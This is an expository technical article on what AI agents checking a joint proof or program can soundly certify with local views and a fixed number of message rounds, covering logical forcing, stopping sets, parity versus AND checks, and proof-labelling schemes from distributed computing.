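# Sound local checking among AI agents with a fixed number of message rounds: what it can and cannot certify

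## What it means for agents to certify their joint output

AI agents often produce one piece of work together, such as a long proof or a large program. Each agent drafts a part, and other agents or programs check the parts and pass on what they find. Checking is local when each checker sees only a few neighbouring parts of the work. It is bounded when the agents must stop after a fixed number of exchanges, however large the work is. The question is how much of a joint output local, bounded checking can certify if it may leave some parts uncertified but must never certify a false one.

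*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking mathematical research that has most of the elements of joint certification. A group of language-model agents takes a theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical prose and rewrites both in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. One agent translates the theorem, and others work on the proof. When a goal is too hard to prove directly, an agent splits it into smaller child statements and must show in Lean that they would together imply the parent before anyone works on them. Several agents then work on independent children in parallel, splitting them again where necessary, until the finished pieces form a proof of the theorem. For one result about random logic formulas, the system proved 108 auxiliary statements.

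A *claim* is one yes-or-no statement in the agents' joint output, such as "these three lemmas imply the theorem". A *verifier* is an agent or program that tests a small group of claims together and reports pass, fail or no verdict. Lean, for example, is a verifier that gives no verdict when it runs out of time.

It matters which claim a verifier tests, because a certificate that a formal statement compiles is a poor substitute for one that it is faithful to the original theorem. On 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, between 97 and 99 per cent of the system's formal statements compiled, depending on the underlying model. Only 57 to 62 per cent also passed a review of whether they kept the original theorem's meaning, and the reviewer was itself a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

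Checks of this kind bear on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for the supervisor to check fully. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used its Claude model to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The change added over a million lines, and at the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, faster than anyone could read them. Sumner relied on two reviewing agents for every writing agent, the compiler, and a test suite with a million assertions. A supervisor in this position needs checks that take little effort for each part and do not require anyone to understand the whole at once. Quick checks can miss errors, however. One piece of code compiled cleanly although it would have released the same memory twice,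 and a reviewing agent caught the mistake. For work that a compiler cannot check, researchers have explored other quick checks, such as a debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge.

### Rounds, local views and coverage

An exact account of what agents can certify requires a model of who can learn what. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) uses a network in which each claim has an agent responsible for it, and that agent is linked to every verifier that tests the claim. In a *round*, agents send messages to their neighbours and update on what they receive. An agent starts with only its own observation. After one round it can also have information from its neighbours, and after two rounds it can have information from its neighbours' neighbours.

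An agent's *local view* is everything it can have learned after a given number of rounds. All of it comes from agents within a fixed distance, however long or well designed the messages are. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik count a message to the verifiers and the verifiers' reply as one round, so each of their rounds widens the view by two links. After a starting exchange and three further rounds, the view reaches eight links, so a flaw fifty links away cannot affect it.

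Real systems fit this model to varying degrees. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), about 3,300 agents translated a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean, coordinating through shared files and reviews of proposed changes, without a dedicated messaging system. Any agent with access to the shared files could in principle open a distant one, so an agent's view is limited by how much of the roughly 130,000 lines it actually reads. A count of links only approximates that limit.

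When the rounds are over, the protocol outputs one of three things for each claim: true, false, or no value. To *certify* a claim is to output a definite value under a stated guarantee that the value is correct. To *abstain* is to output no value, which leaves the claim unresolved. A protocol is *sound* if it never certifies a false value. In symbols, write X for the true value of a claim, X̂ for the protocol's output and "?" for abstention. Soundness then requires, for every claim,

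Pr(X̂ ≠ ? and X̂ ≠ X) = 0.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a protocol that abstains on every claim never certifies a false one. A developer who reports that a checking system has never certified anything false therefore hasn't yet shown that it is useful. We also need to know its *coverage*, the share of claims that it certifies. A protocol that guesses on every claim has full coverage but is not sound, so we want to know the largest coverage that a sound protocol can achieve.

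In the model of Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, soundness comes from the inputs. An agent's own observation and a verifier's report are each either right or missing, and a message arrives intact or not at all. If agents draw only conclusions that follow from such inputs, no false value can arise in any later round. If even one checker confidently passes a bad step, this guarantee fails, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik place that case outside their theory. They also define "correct" by the verifier's standard, so for code with a test suite, the claim is that the code passes the tests.

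### Two worlds that look the same

The limits on sound checking follow from a short argument that needs only two claims and one test. Let A be the claim that a first lemma is valid and B the claim that a second lemma is valid. The agents behind A and B have both failed to reach a verdict of their own. One verifier tests the two lemmas together and passes them only if both are valid. Each lemma may be valid or invalid, so there are four possible cases.

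| World | A | B | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | pass |
| 2 | true | false | fail |
| 3 | false | true | fail |
| 4 | false | false | fail |

If the test fails, the agents can rule out World 1, but they have the same evidence in World 2 and World 3, namely two missing verdicts and one failure. Any fixed rule for turning evidence into outputs therefore gives the same output for A in both worlds. Outputting "true" would be wrong in World 3 and outputting "false" would be wrong in World 2, so a sound protocol must abstain on A. By the same reasoning, it must abstain on B. Coverage is zero, even though the agents have learned that at least one of the lemmas is invalid. They could certify that weaker statement if someone had listed it as a claim, but an editor would still not know which lemma to repair.

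More rounds of messages between the two agents and the verifier cannot distinguish World 2 from World 3, because the agents compute every message from evidence that is identical in both. Distinguishing them requires a new observation, such as the first agent checking its lemma again. If the agent finds the lemma valid, only World 2 remains, and the protocol can certify that A is true and B is false. If the agent finds the lemma invalid, Worlds 3 and 4 both remain. The protocol can then certify that A is false, but B stays unresolved because the failure now has an explanation that does not involve B.

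Good odds do not make a guess sound either. Suppose that 99 per cent of lemmas like the first and 90 per cent of lemmas like the second are valid, independently of each other. The probabilities of Worlds 2, 3 and 4 are then 0.099, 0.009 and 0.001, for a total of 0.109. Given the failure, World 2 has probability 0.099/0.109, or about 91 per cent. A protocol that guessed World 2 would be right most of the time, but it would sometimes certify something false. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik make the same point, noting that a protocol allowed to guess the most likely value can fail less often than one that abstains, but will produce some wrong outputs.

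A protocol cannot avoid this limit by randomizing its output either. If it outputs "A is true" with probability q whenever it has this evidence, it errs with probability at least q × 0.010, where 0.010 is the combined probability of Worlds 3 and 4. Soundness requires the probability of error to be zero, so q must be zero.

A sound protocol may certify a value for a claim only if the claim has that value in every world that has nonzero probability, however small, and produces the same local view. The rule that certifies exactly when this condition holds, and abstains otherwise, has the highest coverage that any sound protocol can reach with those views. The argument does not depend on how intelligent the agents are. A better model may observe more, and so distinguish two worlds that looked the same to a weaker one, but it cannot distinguish them by reasoning more about the same evidence.

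### Three guarantees under one name

"Soundness" has two other common meanings in the literature on checking, and results about one do not carry over to another without work.

Under the definition above, a scheme is sound if no certified value is ever wrong. Research on networks that check themselves uses the word differently. In *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics* (Maldonado, Montealegre and colleagues, 2023), an untrusted prover gives each node in a network a short string, and the nodes compare strings with their neighbours and then accept or reject. The scheme is sound if at least one node rejects whenever the configuration as a whole is wrong, whatever strings the prover chose. It must also be complete, meaning that if the configuration is right, some choice of strings makes every node accept. Completeness rules out the trivial scheme in which every node always rejects.

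The failed joint test shows how much these two guarantees differ. At least one of the two lemmas is invalid and the verifier objected, so the guarantee about objections is met, but the protocol certified neither lemma. An objection rejects the joint output as a whole and need not locate the fault. A node's acceptance doesn't show that its own part is valid either, because the guarantee requires only one objection, which may come from a distant node.

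*Strong and Hiding Distributed Certification of Bipartiteness* (2025) uses a stricter condition than ordinary soundness, under which the accepting nodes must by themselves form a correct instance. A network is bipartite if one can divide its nodes into two groups so that every link runs between the groups, which is impossible for a triangle of three linked nodes. In a network that contains two separate triangles, a single rejecting node in one triangle satisfies ordinary soundness, even if all three nodes of the other accept. The stricter condition requires a rejection in each triangle. This is closer to a statement about parts, though it still describes the accepting nodes as a group.

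Under the remaining meaning, the checker may accept a wrong claim, but with probability at most ε over its own random choices. Interactive proofs, in which a checker puts random questions to a powerful prover, give guarantees of this form. The argument from two worlds still applies, however small ε is. If the checker's view has the same probability distribution in a world where the claim is true and a world where it is false, the checker accepts equally often in both. If it accepts the false claim at most 1 per cent of the time, it also accepts the true one at most 1 per cent of the time, so it is nearly useless for that claim. Random questions help by making the two worlds look different to the checker most of the time.

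### Agreement and votes

Agreement among the agents is not the same as any of these guarantees, although it is much easier to measure. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) gives a procedure for certifying words for use between two agents. Both agents apply a word to a sample of events, and the word enters their shared vocabulary only if a bound on their rate of contradiction falls below a set threshold and both have taken a position on enough of the events. The procedure certifies, at a given confidence level, that the agents rarely contradict each other, but two agents that misunderstand a word in the same way would also pass.

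Voting works better when one question has one hidden answer and the agents err independently, each doing a little better than chance. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik distinguish this case from the ones their theory addresses. In this case, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. The figure never reaches 100 per cent, so a vote can certify a false value and is therefore not sound. The gain also depends on independence, which agents running on the same underlying model may well lack. In the example of the two lemmas, ten agents who all reason from the odds will all declare the second lemma invalid. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the one failed test they all started from, and in World 3 all ten are wrong.

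Agents that adjust to their neighbours can also end in a state that is misleading about the group. Maldonado and colleagues consider networks in which each node repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. Such a network can settle with every node agreeing with most of its neighbours, even though some of these local majorities differ from the overall majority. It can also never settle, as when two linked nodes start with opposite opinions and swap them forever. No local algorithm can decide even which opinion has the most supporters initially, since that would require counting nodes beyond its reach.

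## Seven agents checking a four-step proof

In the example of the two lemmas, one failed joint test showed that something was wrong but not where. Several overlapping tests can do better, because a value that one test settles becomes evidence for another. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik illustrate this with seven agents that check a short proof that the sum of two even integers, n and m, is even:

1. Since n is even, n = 2k for some integer k.
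2. Since m is even, m = 2j for some integer j.
3. Therefore n + m = 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1).
4. Since k + j + 1 is an integer, n + m is even.

Step 3 is wrong because 2k + 2j equals 2(k + j). Step 4 still counts as valid because its claim is only that the conclusion follows from the line before it. With 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, the true values of the four claims are (1, 1, 0, 1). The agents try to certify a value for each step as well as for the whole proof.

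Four of the agents are step checkers that each judge one step in isolation. The other three are verifiers that re-derive a group of steps and pass it only if every step is valid. The front check covers steps 1, 2 and 3, the back check covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and the outer check covers steps 1 and 4. In the run that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik trace, the checkers of steps 1 and 2 find their steps valid, while the checkers of steps 3 and 4 abstain. The front check fails, the back check runs out of time, and the outer check passes.

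The step checkers now send their verdicts to the joint checks that cover their steps, and the joint checks reply.

| Joint check | Own verdict | Messages received | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front (1, 2, 3) | fail | 1 valid, 2 valid, 3 unknown | step 3 invalid; no value for 1 or 2 |
| Back (2, 3, 4) | none | 2 valid, 3 unknown, 4 unknown | no value for any step |
| Outer (1, 4) | pass | 1 valid, 4 unknown | steps 1 and 4 valid |

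The outer check's pass shows that step 4 is valid, even though its own checker abstained. The front check's failure means that at least one of its three steps is invalid, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, step 3 must be the invalid one. The timeout doesn't change the result, because the front check has already located the flaw. The agents end with the correct result, (1, 1, 0, 1), although the only agent assigned to step 3 alone gave no verdict.

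One exchange was enough in this run, but a second would have been necessary if the front check had timed out and the back check had failed. In that case, the back check cannot determine after the first exchange whether step 3 or step 4 is at fault, because both are still unknown to it. The outer check has certified step 4, however, and when step 4's checker passes this on in the second exchange, the back check can identify step 3 as the flaw.

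### The logical-forcing rule

All the joint checks follow one rule, which Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call *logical forcing*. Each message about a claim is a set of values that the claim may still have: {1}, {0}, or {0, 1} if the sender does not know. Suppose that a check computes a function f of d claims and reports the verdict z, with 1 for pass and 0 for fail. Let M_k be the set it has received for claim k. For claim j, the check replies with the set

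Γ_j = { b : f(x_1, …, x_j = b, …, x_d) = z for some choice of each other x_k from M_k }.

The check tries each value b for the claim. It keeps b if b, together with some values of the other claims that fit their messages, would produce the verdict the check reached. If only one value remains, the check certifies it. A check without a verdict always replies {0, 1}. The agent responsible for the claim then keeps only the values that appear in every reply and in its own observation.

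For the front check, f is 1 only if all three steps are valid, and z is 0. To find the value of step 3, the check tries b = 1. Steps 1 and 2 are valid, so b = 1 would have produced a pass. Since the result was a failure, the value must be 0. For step 1, the check must allow for either value of step 3. Both b = 0 and b = 1 are then compatible with a failure, so the check sends no value.

The rule is sound if the observations and verdicts are correct. The true values of the other claims are always among the candidates, and together with the true value of claim j they produce the actual verdict. Every reply therefore contains the true value, and a reply with only one value must be right. More information can only shrink these sets, so the agents never have to withdraw a certified value. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also prove that forcing is the best sound rule in very large networks with few short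 loops, in the sense that no other sound local protocol with a fixed number of rounds leaves a smaller share of claims unresolved.

### Why a pass tells more than a failure

The joint checks in the example compute AND, so they pass only if every claim in the group is valid. A test suite or proof assistant does the same when it accepts or rejects a block of work. A pass certifies every claim in the group at once, even if nothing was known about any of them. A failure certifies that a particular claim is invalid only if all the others are already known to be valid.

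Suppose that 70 per cent of claims are valid, independently of each other, and that a working check covers four of them. If one of these claims is valid, the check passes whenever the other three are also valid, with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. If that claim is invalid, the check can locate it only when the other three are valid and the check has received a message confirming each of them. If each message is available 80 per cent of the time, the probability of locating the invalid claim is 0.7³ × 0.8³, or about 18 per cent. Agents that rely on AND checks will therefore tend to leave a larger share of their errors unresolved than of their correct claims, although an editor most needs to find the errors.

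A *parity check*, or XOR check, doesn't have this asymmetry. It reports whether the number of valid claims in its group is odd or even. When all the claims but one are known, the check determines the last one, whatever values the others have. If two are unknown, the check can't determine either of them.

| Other claims in the group | AND check, pass | AND check, fail | Parity check |
|---|---|---|---|
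| All known and valid | certifies the claim as valid | certifies the claim as invalid | certifies the claim |
| All known, one invalid | cannot occur | no value | certifies the claim |
| At least one unknown | certifies the claim as valid | no value | no value |

In practice, a known invalid claim can keep a check from settling another claim. Suppose the example had no outer check and the back check had failed. The front check would still identify step 3 as the flaw, but that flaw would fully explain the back check's failure, so step 4 would stay unresolved. A parity check on the same group could have settled step 4. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show that parity checks and their negations are the only yes-or-no checks that always settle the last unknown claim. To do so, a check's verdict must change whenever any one claim changes, and only these checks have that property.

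Parity checks come from the theory of error-correcting codes. A sender adds extra bits to a message so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If some bits go missing, the receiver can fill in any bit that is the only one missing from a group, which may allow others to be filled in. Logical forcing extends this procedure to other kinds of check. But a code designer can choose the groups freely, while a designer of agent systems has to use the relations already in the task, which are seldom parities.

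### Three ways to break the example

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik then change the original run in three ways, each of which leaves the flaw in step 3 unresolved.

If the front check also times out, neither of the checks that cover step 3 returns a result. The outer check still certifies step 4, but it doesn't cover step 3. The remedy is to rerun one of the two checks that timed out, with more time, or to add another verifier.

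If instead all the original verdicts stand but the checker of step 2 also abstains, the failed front check covers two unknown steps, as the joint test of the two lemmas did. The evidence is that step 1 is valid, the front check failed and the outer check passed. This fits the true values (1, 1, 0, 1), but it also fits (1, 0, 1, 1), in which step 2 is flawed and step 3 is valid. A sound protocol must therefore abstain on steps 2 and 3, however many rounds it runs.

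Giving the back check more time would not help, because it covers both steps and would fail in both worlds. The agents need to regroup the checks so that at least one of them treats the two steps differently.

The last variation keeps the original verdicts and observations, but the message from the front check to the checker of step 3 is lost. The front check has worked out that step 3 is invalid, but the step's checker never learns this. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that a broken link stays broken, as when one agent writes its results in a format that another cannot read, so resending the message does not help. The designer has to repair the link or provide another route. The back check would have been such a route if it had not timed out, since it too could have identified the flaw once it learned that step 4 was valid.

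### Stopping sets

In each variation, the agents are left with a *stopping set*, a group of claims that forcing cannot certify. A set of claims is a stopping set if it is nonempty, the agent responsible for each claim abstained, and no check can certify any claim in the set even if it receives every value from outside the set that working links can deliver. When the checker of step 2 abstains, steps 2 and 3 form a stopping set. In the other two variations, step 3 alone forms one.

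The term "stopping set" comes from coding theory, where all the checks are parities and every check reports. *On the Stopping Distance and the Stopping Redundancy of Codes*, by Schwartz and Vardy, explains that a set of missing bits is a stopping set if every check that touches it touches at least two of its members. One can therefore find all the stopping sets just by knowing which checks touch which bits. With AND checks, stopping sets also depend on the verdicts, so the same two claims on the same network can form a stopping set in one run and not in another. If step 3 had been valid in the variation with two unknown steps, for example, the front check would have passed and certified both of them.

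When the agents apply forcing until nothing changes, the claims left over are always the largest stopping set among those that were unresolved at the start. The proof has two halves:

- The process must end, because each productive exchange resolves at least one claim and there are finitely many. When it ends, no check can certify any of the remaining claims, so if any remain, they form a stopping set.
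- No stopping set ever loses a member. As long as all of its claims are unresolved, the checks know at most the values outside it. By definition, even all of those values are not enough to certify any of its claims, and knowing fewer of them cannot help.

The leftover claims are therefore the largest stopping set, because they form a stopping set and contain all the others. So the order in which the agents send their messages does not affect the final result.

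The number of rounds affects the result if the agents stop early. Suppose a parity check links each claim in a row of a thousand to the next, and the agents start out knowing only the first claim's value. Each exchange then resolves one more claim. The row contains no stopping set, but agents that stop after ten exchanges will leave almost all the claims unresolved.

### Removing small stopping sets

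Small stopping sets deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to cause trouble, as *Refined Upper Bounds on Stopping Redundancy of Binary Linear Codes* (2014) notes for codes. If each agent independently abstains in 20 per cent of runs, two particular agents both abstain in 4 per cent of runs, while ten particular agents all abstain in about one run in ten million.

A designer can remove these sets by adding checks. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik consider the list of all stopping sets with at most k claims in a given run. If, for every set on the list, at least one added check can certify at least one of its claims, then no stopping set with at most k claims remains. Adding checks cannot create new stopping sets, because the old checks still work, and every set on the list now contains a claim that an added check can certify. When the original process leaves at most k claims unresolved,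 the enlarged network resolves all of them.

The condition must cover every small set, not just the largest. In the variation where steps 2 and 3 are both unknown, an added check on steps 3 and 4 fails. Since step 4 is valid, the flaw must be in step 3. But step 2 remains unresolved, because the flaw in step 3 is enough to explain the front check's failure. Step 2 was a stopping set by itself, and the added check doesn't include it. Adding a check on steps 1 and 2 instead resolves both unknowns. It passes, which certifies step 2, and the front check's failure then shows that step 3 is flawed.

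Designers rarely know in advance where the agents will get stuck, so they may prefer to add checks at random. Let N be the number of small stopping sets and q the lowest probability, over all of these sets, that one random check can break into a given set. Let ζ be the probability that an added check returns nothing usable, and δ the acceptable probability that any of the sets survives. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show that it is enough to add

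m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (q(1 − ζ))

independently chosen checks. Each check breaks into a given set with probability at least q(1 − ζ), so all m of them miss it with probability at most (1 − q(1 − ζ))^m, which is less than e^(−mq(1 − ζ)). Multiplying by N bounds the probability that any set survives.

With a thousand small stopping sets, q = 0.1, ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 122 checks. With a million sets it is only 194, because it grows with the logarithm of N. The value of q matters much more, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik warn that it can be very small if the designer samples carelessly. If there are a thousand claims and each added check covers two of them, chosen uniformly, the probability that a check includes exactly one member of a particular stuck pair is about 0.4 per cent, and the bound rises from 122 to more than 3,000. To keep q high, a designer has to aim the checks at places where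 agents tend to get stuck, for instance by using logs of earlier runs.

### What forcing can miss

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik describe a stopping set as a cluster that the local agents cannot resolve. This is correct for agents that use forcing, but it isn't always correct for agents that can send richer messages. The following counterexample is an original derivation and does not come from their paper. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three claims whose agents have all abstained, and let three parity checks report

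- x₁ + x₂ = a
- x₂ + x₃ = b
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = c

where the sums are modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Every check has at least two unknown claims, so forcing certifies nothing and all three claims form a stopping set. Yet the equations have exactly one solution. Adding the first and third gives x₃ = a + c, and adding the second and third gives x₁ = b + c. Substituting into the first gives x₂ = a + b + c. If the checks report a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, for example, the claims must be (1, 0, 1).

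Agents can find this solution if the checks send them whole equations. The agent responsible for x₂ is linked to all three checks, so after one exchange it has their equations and can solve them. A second exchange can deliver the answers to the other two agents. The protocol is sound because the solution follows from correct verdicts. In this example it certifies every claim, while forcing certifies none.

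Forcing fails because it sends information about only one claim at a time. The first check requires x₁ and x₂ to add up to a, but this can't be expressed as a set of values for x₁ or for x₂, so the information goes no further. The loss matters here because the first and third checks share both claims, which creates a short loop in the network. In a network without loops, two checks share at most one claim, and single-claim messages lose nothing.

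For parity checks, a simple rank test shows whether a stopping set limits every sound protocol. *Limits of Weight-Bounded Redundant Checks for Peeling Decoding* (Zhu, 2026) uses the fact that the values in a set are uniquely determined exactly when the equations, restricted to that set, have rank equal to the number of unknowns. The counterexample has three unknowns and rank three, so the evidence determines all of them. When the rank is lower than the number of unknowns, at least two solutions fit the evidence, so no sound protocol can resolve the whole set.

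Agents can also escape such a stopping set by adding equations that follow from the existing ones. In the counterexample, adding the second and third equations together gives a parity check whose only unknown is x₁. Once the agents include it, forcing resolves all three claims without any new observation. A code's stopping sets therefore depend on which equations the designer writes down, even when the equations together carry the same information. Schwartz and Vardy prove that, for any such code, enough derived equations will remove every stopping set smaller than the smallest number of missing bits that can leave the answer ambiguous. For one well-known 24-bit code, usually written with 12 equations, 34 are enough. For some families of codes, however, the number of equations needed grows exponentially with the length of the code.

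Small derived equations don't solve the problem in large networks either. Zhu studies random codes in which every bit belongs to the same number of checks, and gives the decoder every derived check up to a size proportional to the logarithm of the code's length. If the constant of proportionality is small enough, the added checks don't increase the share of missing bits that the decoder can tolerate while still recovering almost everything. With probability approaching one, the network also still contains a stopping set that covers a fixed fraction of all the bits, even though the equations determine every bit in the set. Breaking these large sets requires checks that span more and more of the network, so not every check can stay small. The derived checks did markedly reduce failures in Zhu's simulations of short codes, which had 40 to 84 bits.

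Logical checks of different kinds can create the same gap. Suppose one test establishes that at least one of two lemmas is valid, and another establishes that the second lemma is valid if the first is. The second lemma must then be valid, whether or not the first is. Forcing leaves both lemmas unresolved because it never combines the two tests.

The gap disappears when every check is an AND check and all messages arrive. The argument for this is also an original derivation. Suppose that forcing has ended, that some claims are unresolved, and that any combination of values was possible at the start. No passing check covers an unresolved claim, since the pass would have certified it. Any failing check that covers an unresolved claim must also cover either a claim already certified as invalid or a second unresolved claim, since otherwise forcing would have certified the first claim as invalid.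 The evidence is therefore consistent with all the unresolved claims being invalid, and also with any one of them being valid and the rest invalid, because in both cases every failing check covers at least one invalid claim. No sound protocol can certify any of the unresolved claims, even if every agent sees all the evidence. Agents that rely only on test suites or proof assistants can therefore resolve the claims in a stopping set only by making new observations.

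## Networks whose nodes check labels from an untrusted prover

The protocols considered so far are meant to certify individual claims. Older research in distributed computing studies whether the nodes of a network can check that the whole network is in a correct state when each node can inspect only its surroundings. In a *local decision*, each node inspects everything within a fixed distance T, then accepts or rejects. Every node must accept a correct state, and at least one node must reject an incorrect one. The question arose in work on fault tolerance, where a network keeps checking a finished result and a node that rejects can trigger a repair.

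Nodes can check some properties in a single round. Suppose each node has a colour and linked nodes must have different colours. Each node compares its colour with those of its neighbours and rejects if any of them match. As Feuilloley (2019) recounts in *Introduction to local certification*, Naor and Stockmeyer defined a class of such problems in the 1990s, for which nodes can verify a proposed solution by looking a constant distance away.

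### Why a fixed number of rounds cannot detect an odd cycle

Deciding whether a valid colouring exists is harder than checking a given one. With two colours, the nodes around a cycle must alternate, which is possible exactly when the cycle has an even number of nodes.

Suppose a cycle has seven nodes, numbered 1 to 7 in order, and each node sees two links in each direction. Node 4 sees the row 2–3–4–5–6. It would see the same row in a cycle of eight nodes, with a new node 8 between nodes 7 and 1. The cycle of eight has a valid two-colouring, so all its nodes must accept. Node 4 therefore accepts in the cycle of seven as well. Node 1 sees the row 6–7–1–2–3 and accepts for the same reason, but with the new node between nodes 4 and 5. Every node has a link outside its view where a new node would fit, so all seven accept a network that has no two-colouring.

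The argument works for every T, on any odd cycle with at least 2T + 3 nodes. It resembles the argument about the two lemmas, but here each node has its own alternative world. No single even cycle matches what all seven nodes see, so they could find the problem by pooling their views. On a long cycle, pooling takes a number of rounds proportional to the cycle's length. The argument assumes that the nodes don't know this length, because a node that knew it was in a cycle of seven could work out the answer alone.

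### Labels for two-colourability

Korman, Kutten and Peleg studied *proof-labelling schemes*, in which an untrusted prover that sees the whole network gives each node a label to compare with its neighbours' labels. The nodes follow their instructions, and the scheme must be complete and sound in the sense defined earlier for network certification. *Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) states the soundness condition for labels of any length, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by writing longer labels than the scheme asks for.

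One bit per node is enough to prove two-colourability. The prover writes each node's colour as 0 or 1, and a node rejects if any neighbour has the same bit. In a cycle of four, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 make every node accept. In a cycle of five, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 fail because the first and last nodes are neighbours, so both reject. Changing the labels to 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 makes the second and third nodes reject instead. Any labelling of a cycle of five gives some pair of neighbours the same bit, so at least two nodes always reject.

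The prover can choose which pair clashes, so the position of an objection does not show where the network needs repair. Nor does an objection prove that the network has a fault. If a careless prover labels the four-node cycle 0, 0, 1, 1, every node rejects, although the network has a valid two-colouring. The scheme can therefore certify that a two-colouring exists, but not that none exists.

A single node can't certify even that the property holds, because a distant node may have rejected. An observer who would hear of any rejection can certify the property without further rounds if none arrives. The nodes themselves would need enough further rounds for news of a rejection to cross the network.

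### A root name and a distance

Many schemes rely on labels for a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Suppose that someone has marked certain links in a network, and the nodes must check that the marked links form a spanning tree. In the scheme that Feuilloley describes, the prover picks one node as the root and gives every node the root's name and its own distance from the root along the tree. Each node then checks the following:

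- All its neighbours, including those across unmarked links, have the same root name.
- If its distance is 0, the root name is its own name, and its neighbours across marked links all have distance 1.
- If its distance is d > 0, exactly one neighbour across a marked link has distance d − 1, and any others have distance d + 1.

An example network has five nodes, A to E, and the links A–B, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. The table shows one correct marking and several attempts to get an incorrect one accepted.

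| Marked links | Labels | Nodes that reject |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E (a spanning tree) | root A; distances A 0, B 1, C 2, D 2, E 3 | none |
| All five links (B, C and D form a loop) | the same | C and D |
| A–B, B–C, D–E (two separate pieces) | root A; distances A 0, B 1, C 2, D 3, E 4 | D |
| A–B, B–C, D–E | root A; distances A 0, B 1, C 2, D 0, E 1 | D |
| A–B, B–C, D–E | root A for A, B and C, root D for D and E; distances as in the previous row | B, C and D |

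No choice of labels can hide a loop. The node with the largest distance in a loop has two neighbours in it, neither of which is further from the root. It can't accept both, since at most one of its neighbours may be closer. Labels also can't hide a break between two pieces. Each piece needs a node with distance 0, and that node must carry its own name as the root name. An unmarked link somewhere then joins two nodes with different root names, and both reject.

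Names and distances are numbers up to about n, the number of nodes, so each label takes on the order of log n bits. In a network of a million nodes, a name and a distance take about 20 bits each.

A spanning tree also lets the nodes count. Suppose each node in the example has tested its own part of a program, and every part except B's passed. The prover gives each node the number of passes in its branch of the tree, which is 1 for E, 2 for D, 1 for C, 3 for B and 4 for A. Each node checks that its number equals the sum of the numbers directly below it, plus one if its own part passed. The root then knows that four of the five parts passed. The count can still be wrong if a test is faulty or a node misreports its result, because the scheme checks only the prover's arithmetic.

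With such counts, nodes can check which of two opinions has more supporters, which no local algorithm can decide without labels. Maldonado and colleagues extend this to predicting which opinion will lead after many steps in which nodes adopt the majority opinion of their neighbours. Each label lists the steps at which its node changes its opinion, and the neighbours replay the process to check the list. The list records changes only over every second step, so a node that swaps back and forth doesn't need an endless list. On grids and other networks where the number of nodes within a given distance grows slower than exponentially, labels of order log n bits are enough. On arbitrary networks, the labels must grow in proportion to n.

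### How long the labels must be

The prover can certify any property by giving every node a complete map of the network. Each node checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings, then uses the map to decide whether the property holds. The map takes about n² bits, and for some properties no scheme can use much smaller labels. Feuilloley collects the following bounds, which ignore constant factors.

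| Property | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| A given colouring is valid | 0 |
| The network has a valid colouring with k colours | at most log k |
| The marked links form a spanning tree | log n |
| The network has no valid colouring with three colours | between n²/log n and n² |
| The network is symmetric | n² |

Proving that a three-colouring exists differs greatly from proving that none exists, because the prover can show a colouring piece by piece. To prove that none exists, the prover must rule out every possible colouring, and no node can do that from its own surroundings.

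The lower bounds come from cutting correct networks apart and pasting the pieces into an incorrect one that every node still accepts. The simplest case is certifying that a network is a path, a single row of nodes with two ends. The prover can do this by giving each node its distance from one end. If the network is a cycle, a node with the smallest number has two neighbours, neither with a smaller number, so it rejects.

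Giving distances only modulo 3 takes just two bits, but the nodes can then accept a cycle. Suppose a path of eight nodes has the labels 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1. Replacing the links between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 7 and 8 with a link between nodes 2 and 7 turns nodes 2 to 7 into a cycle. Node 2 swaps one neighbour labelled 0 for another, and node 7 swaps one neighbour labelled 1 for another. Every node in the cycle has the same labels around it as before, so they all accept.

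The same thing happens to any scheme whose labels are too short. If each label has s bits, a link can carry 4^s different ordered pairs of labels. Once a path has 3 × 4^s + 2 nodes, it contains 4^s + 1 links spaced three apart, so at least two of these links must carry the same pair. Cutting and joining as before then produces a cycle that every node accepts, and the spacing ensures that the cycle has at least three nodes. A scheme that works on paths of a million nodes therefore needs labels of at least 10 bits, compared with 20 for plain distances.

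This proof goes back to Korman, Kutten and Peleg. It assumes that a node sees its neighbours' labels but not their names, since node 2 could otherwise detect that its neighbour had changed from node 1 to node 7. Göös and Suomela extended it to nodes that see names and look any constant distance away. Their proof cuts many labelled paths into pieces and shows that some of the pieces must fit together into a cycle. The bound is still of order log n, so a somewhat wider view doesn't remove the need for labels.

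### Random questions to the prover

A network is symmetric if some rearrangement of its nodes moves at least one node and leaves the same pairs linked. Labels proving this property need about n² bits in some networks of n nodes, such as those made of two identical halves joined by a long path. Nodes in the middle of the path can compare the halves only through the labels. If the labels were much shorter than a map of one half, two of these networks with different halves would have the same labels along the path. Every node would then accept a network that joined a half of one to a half of the other, even though its halves don't match.

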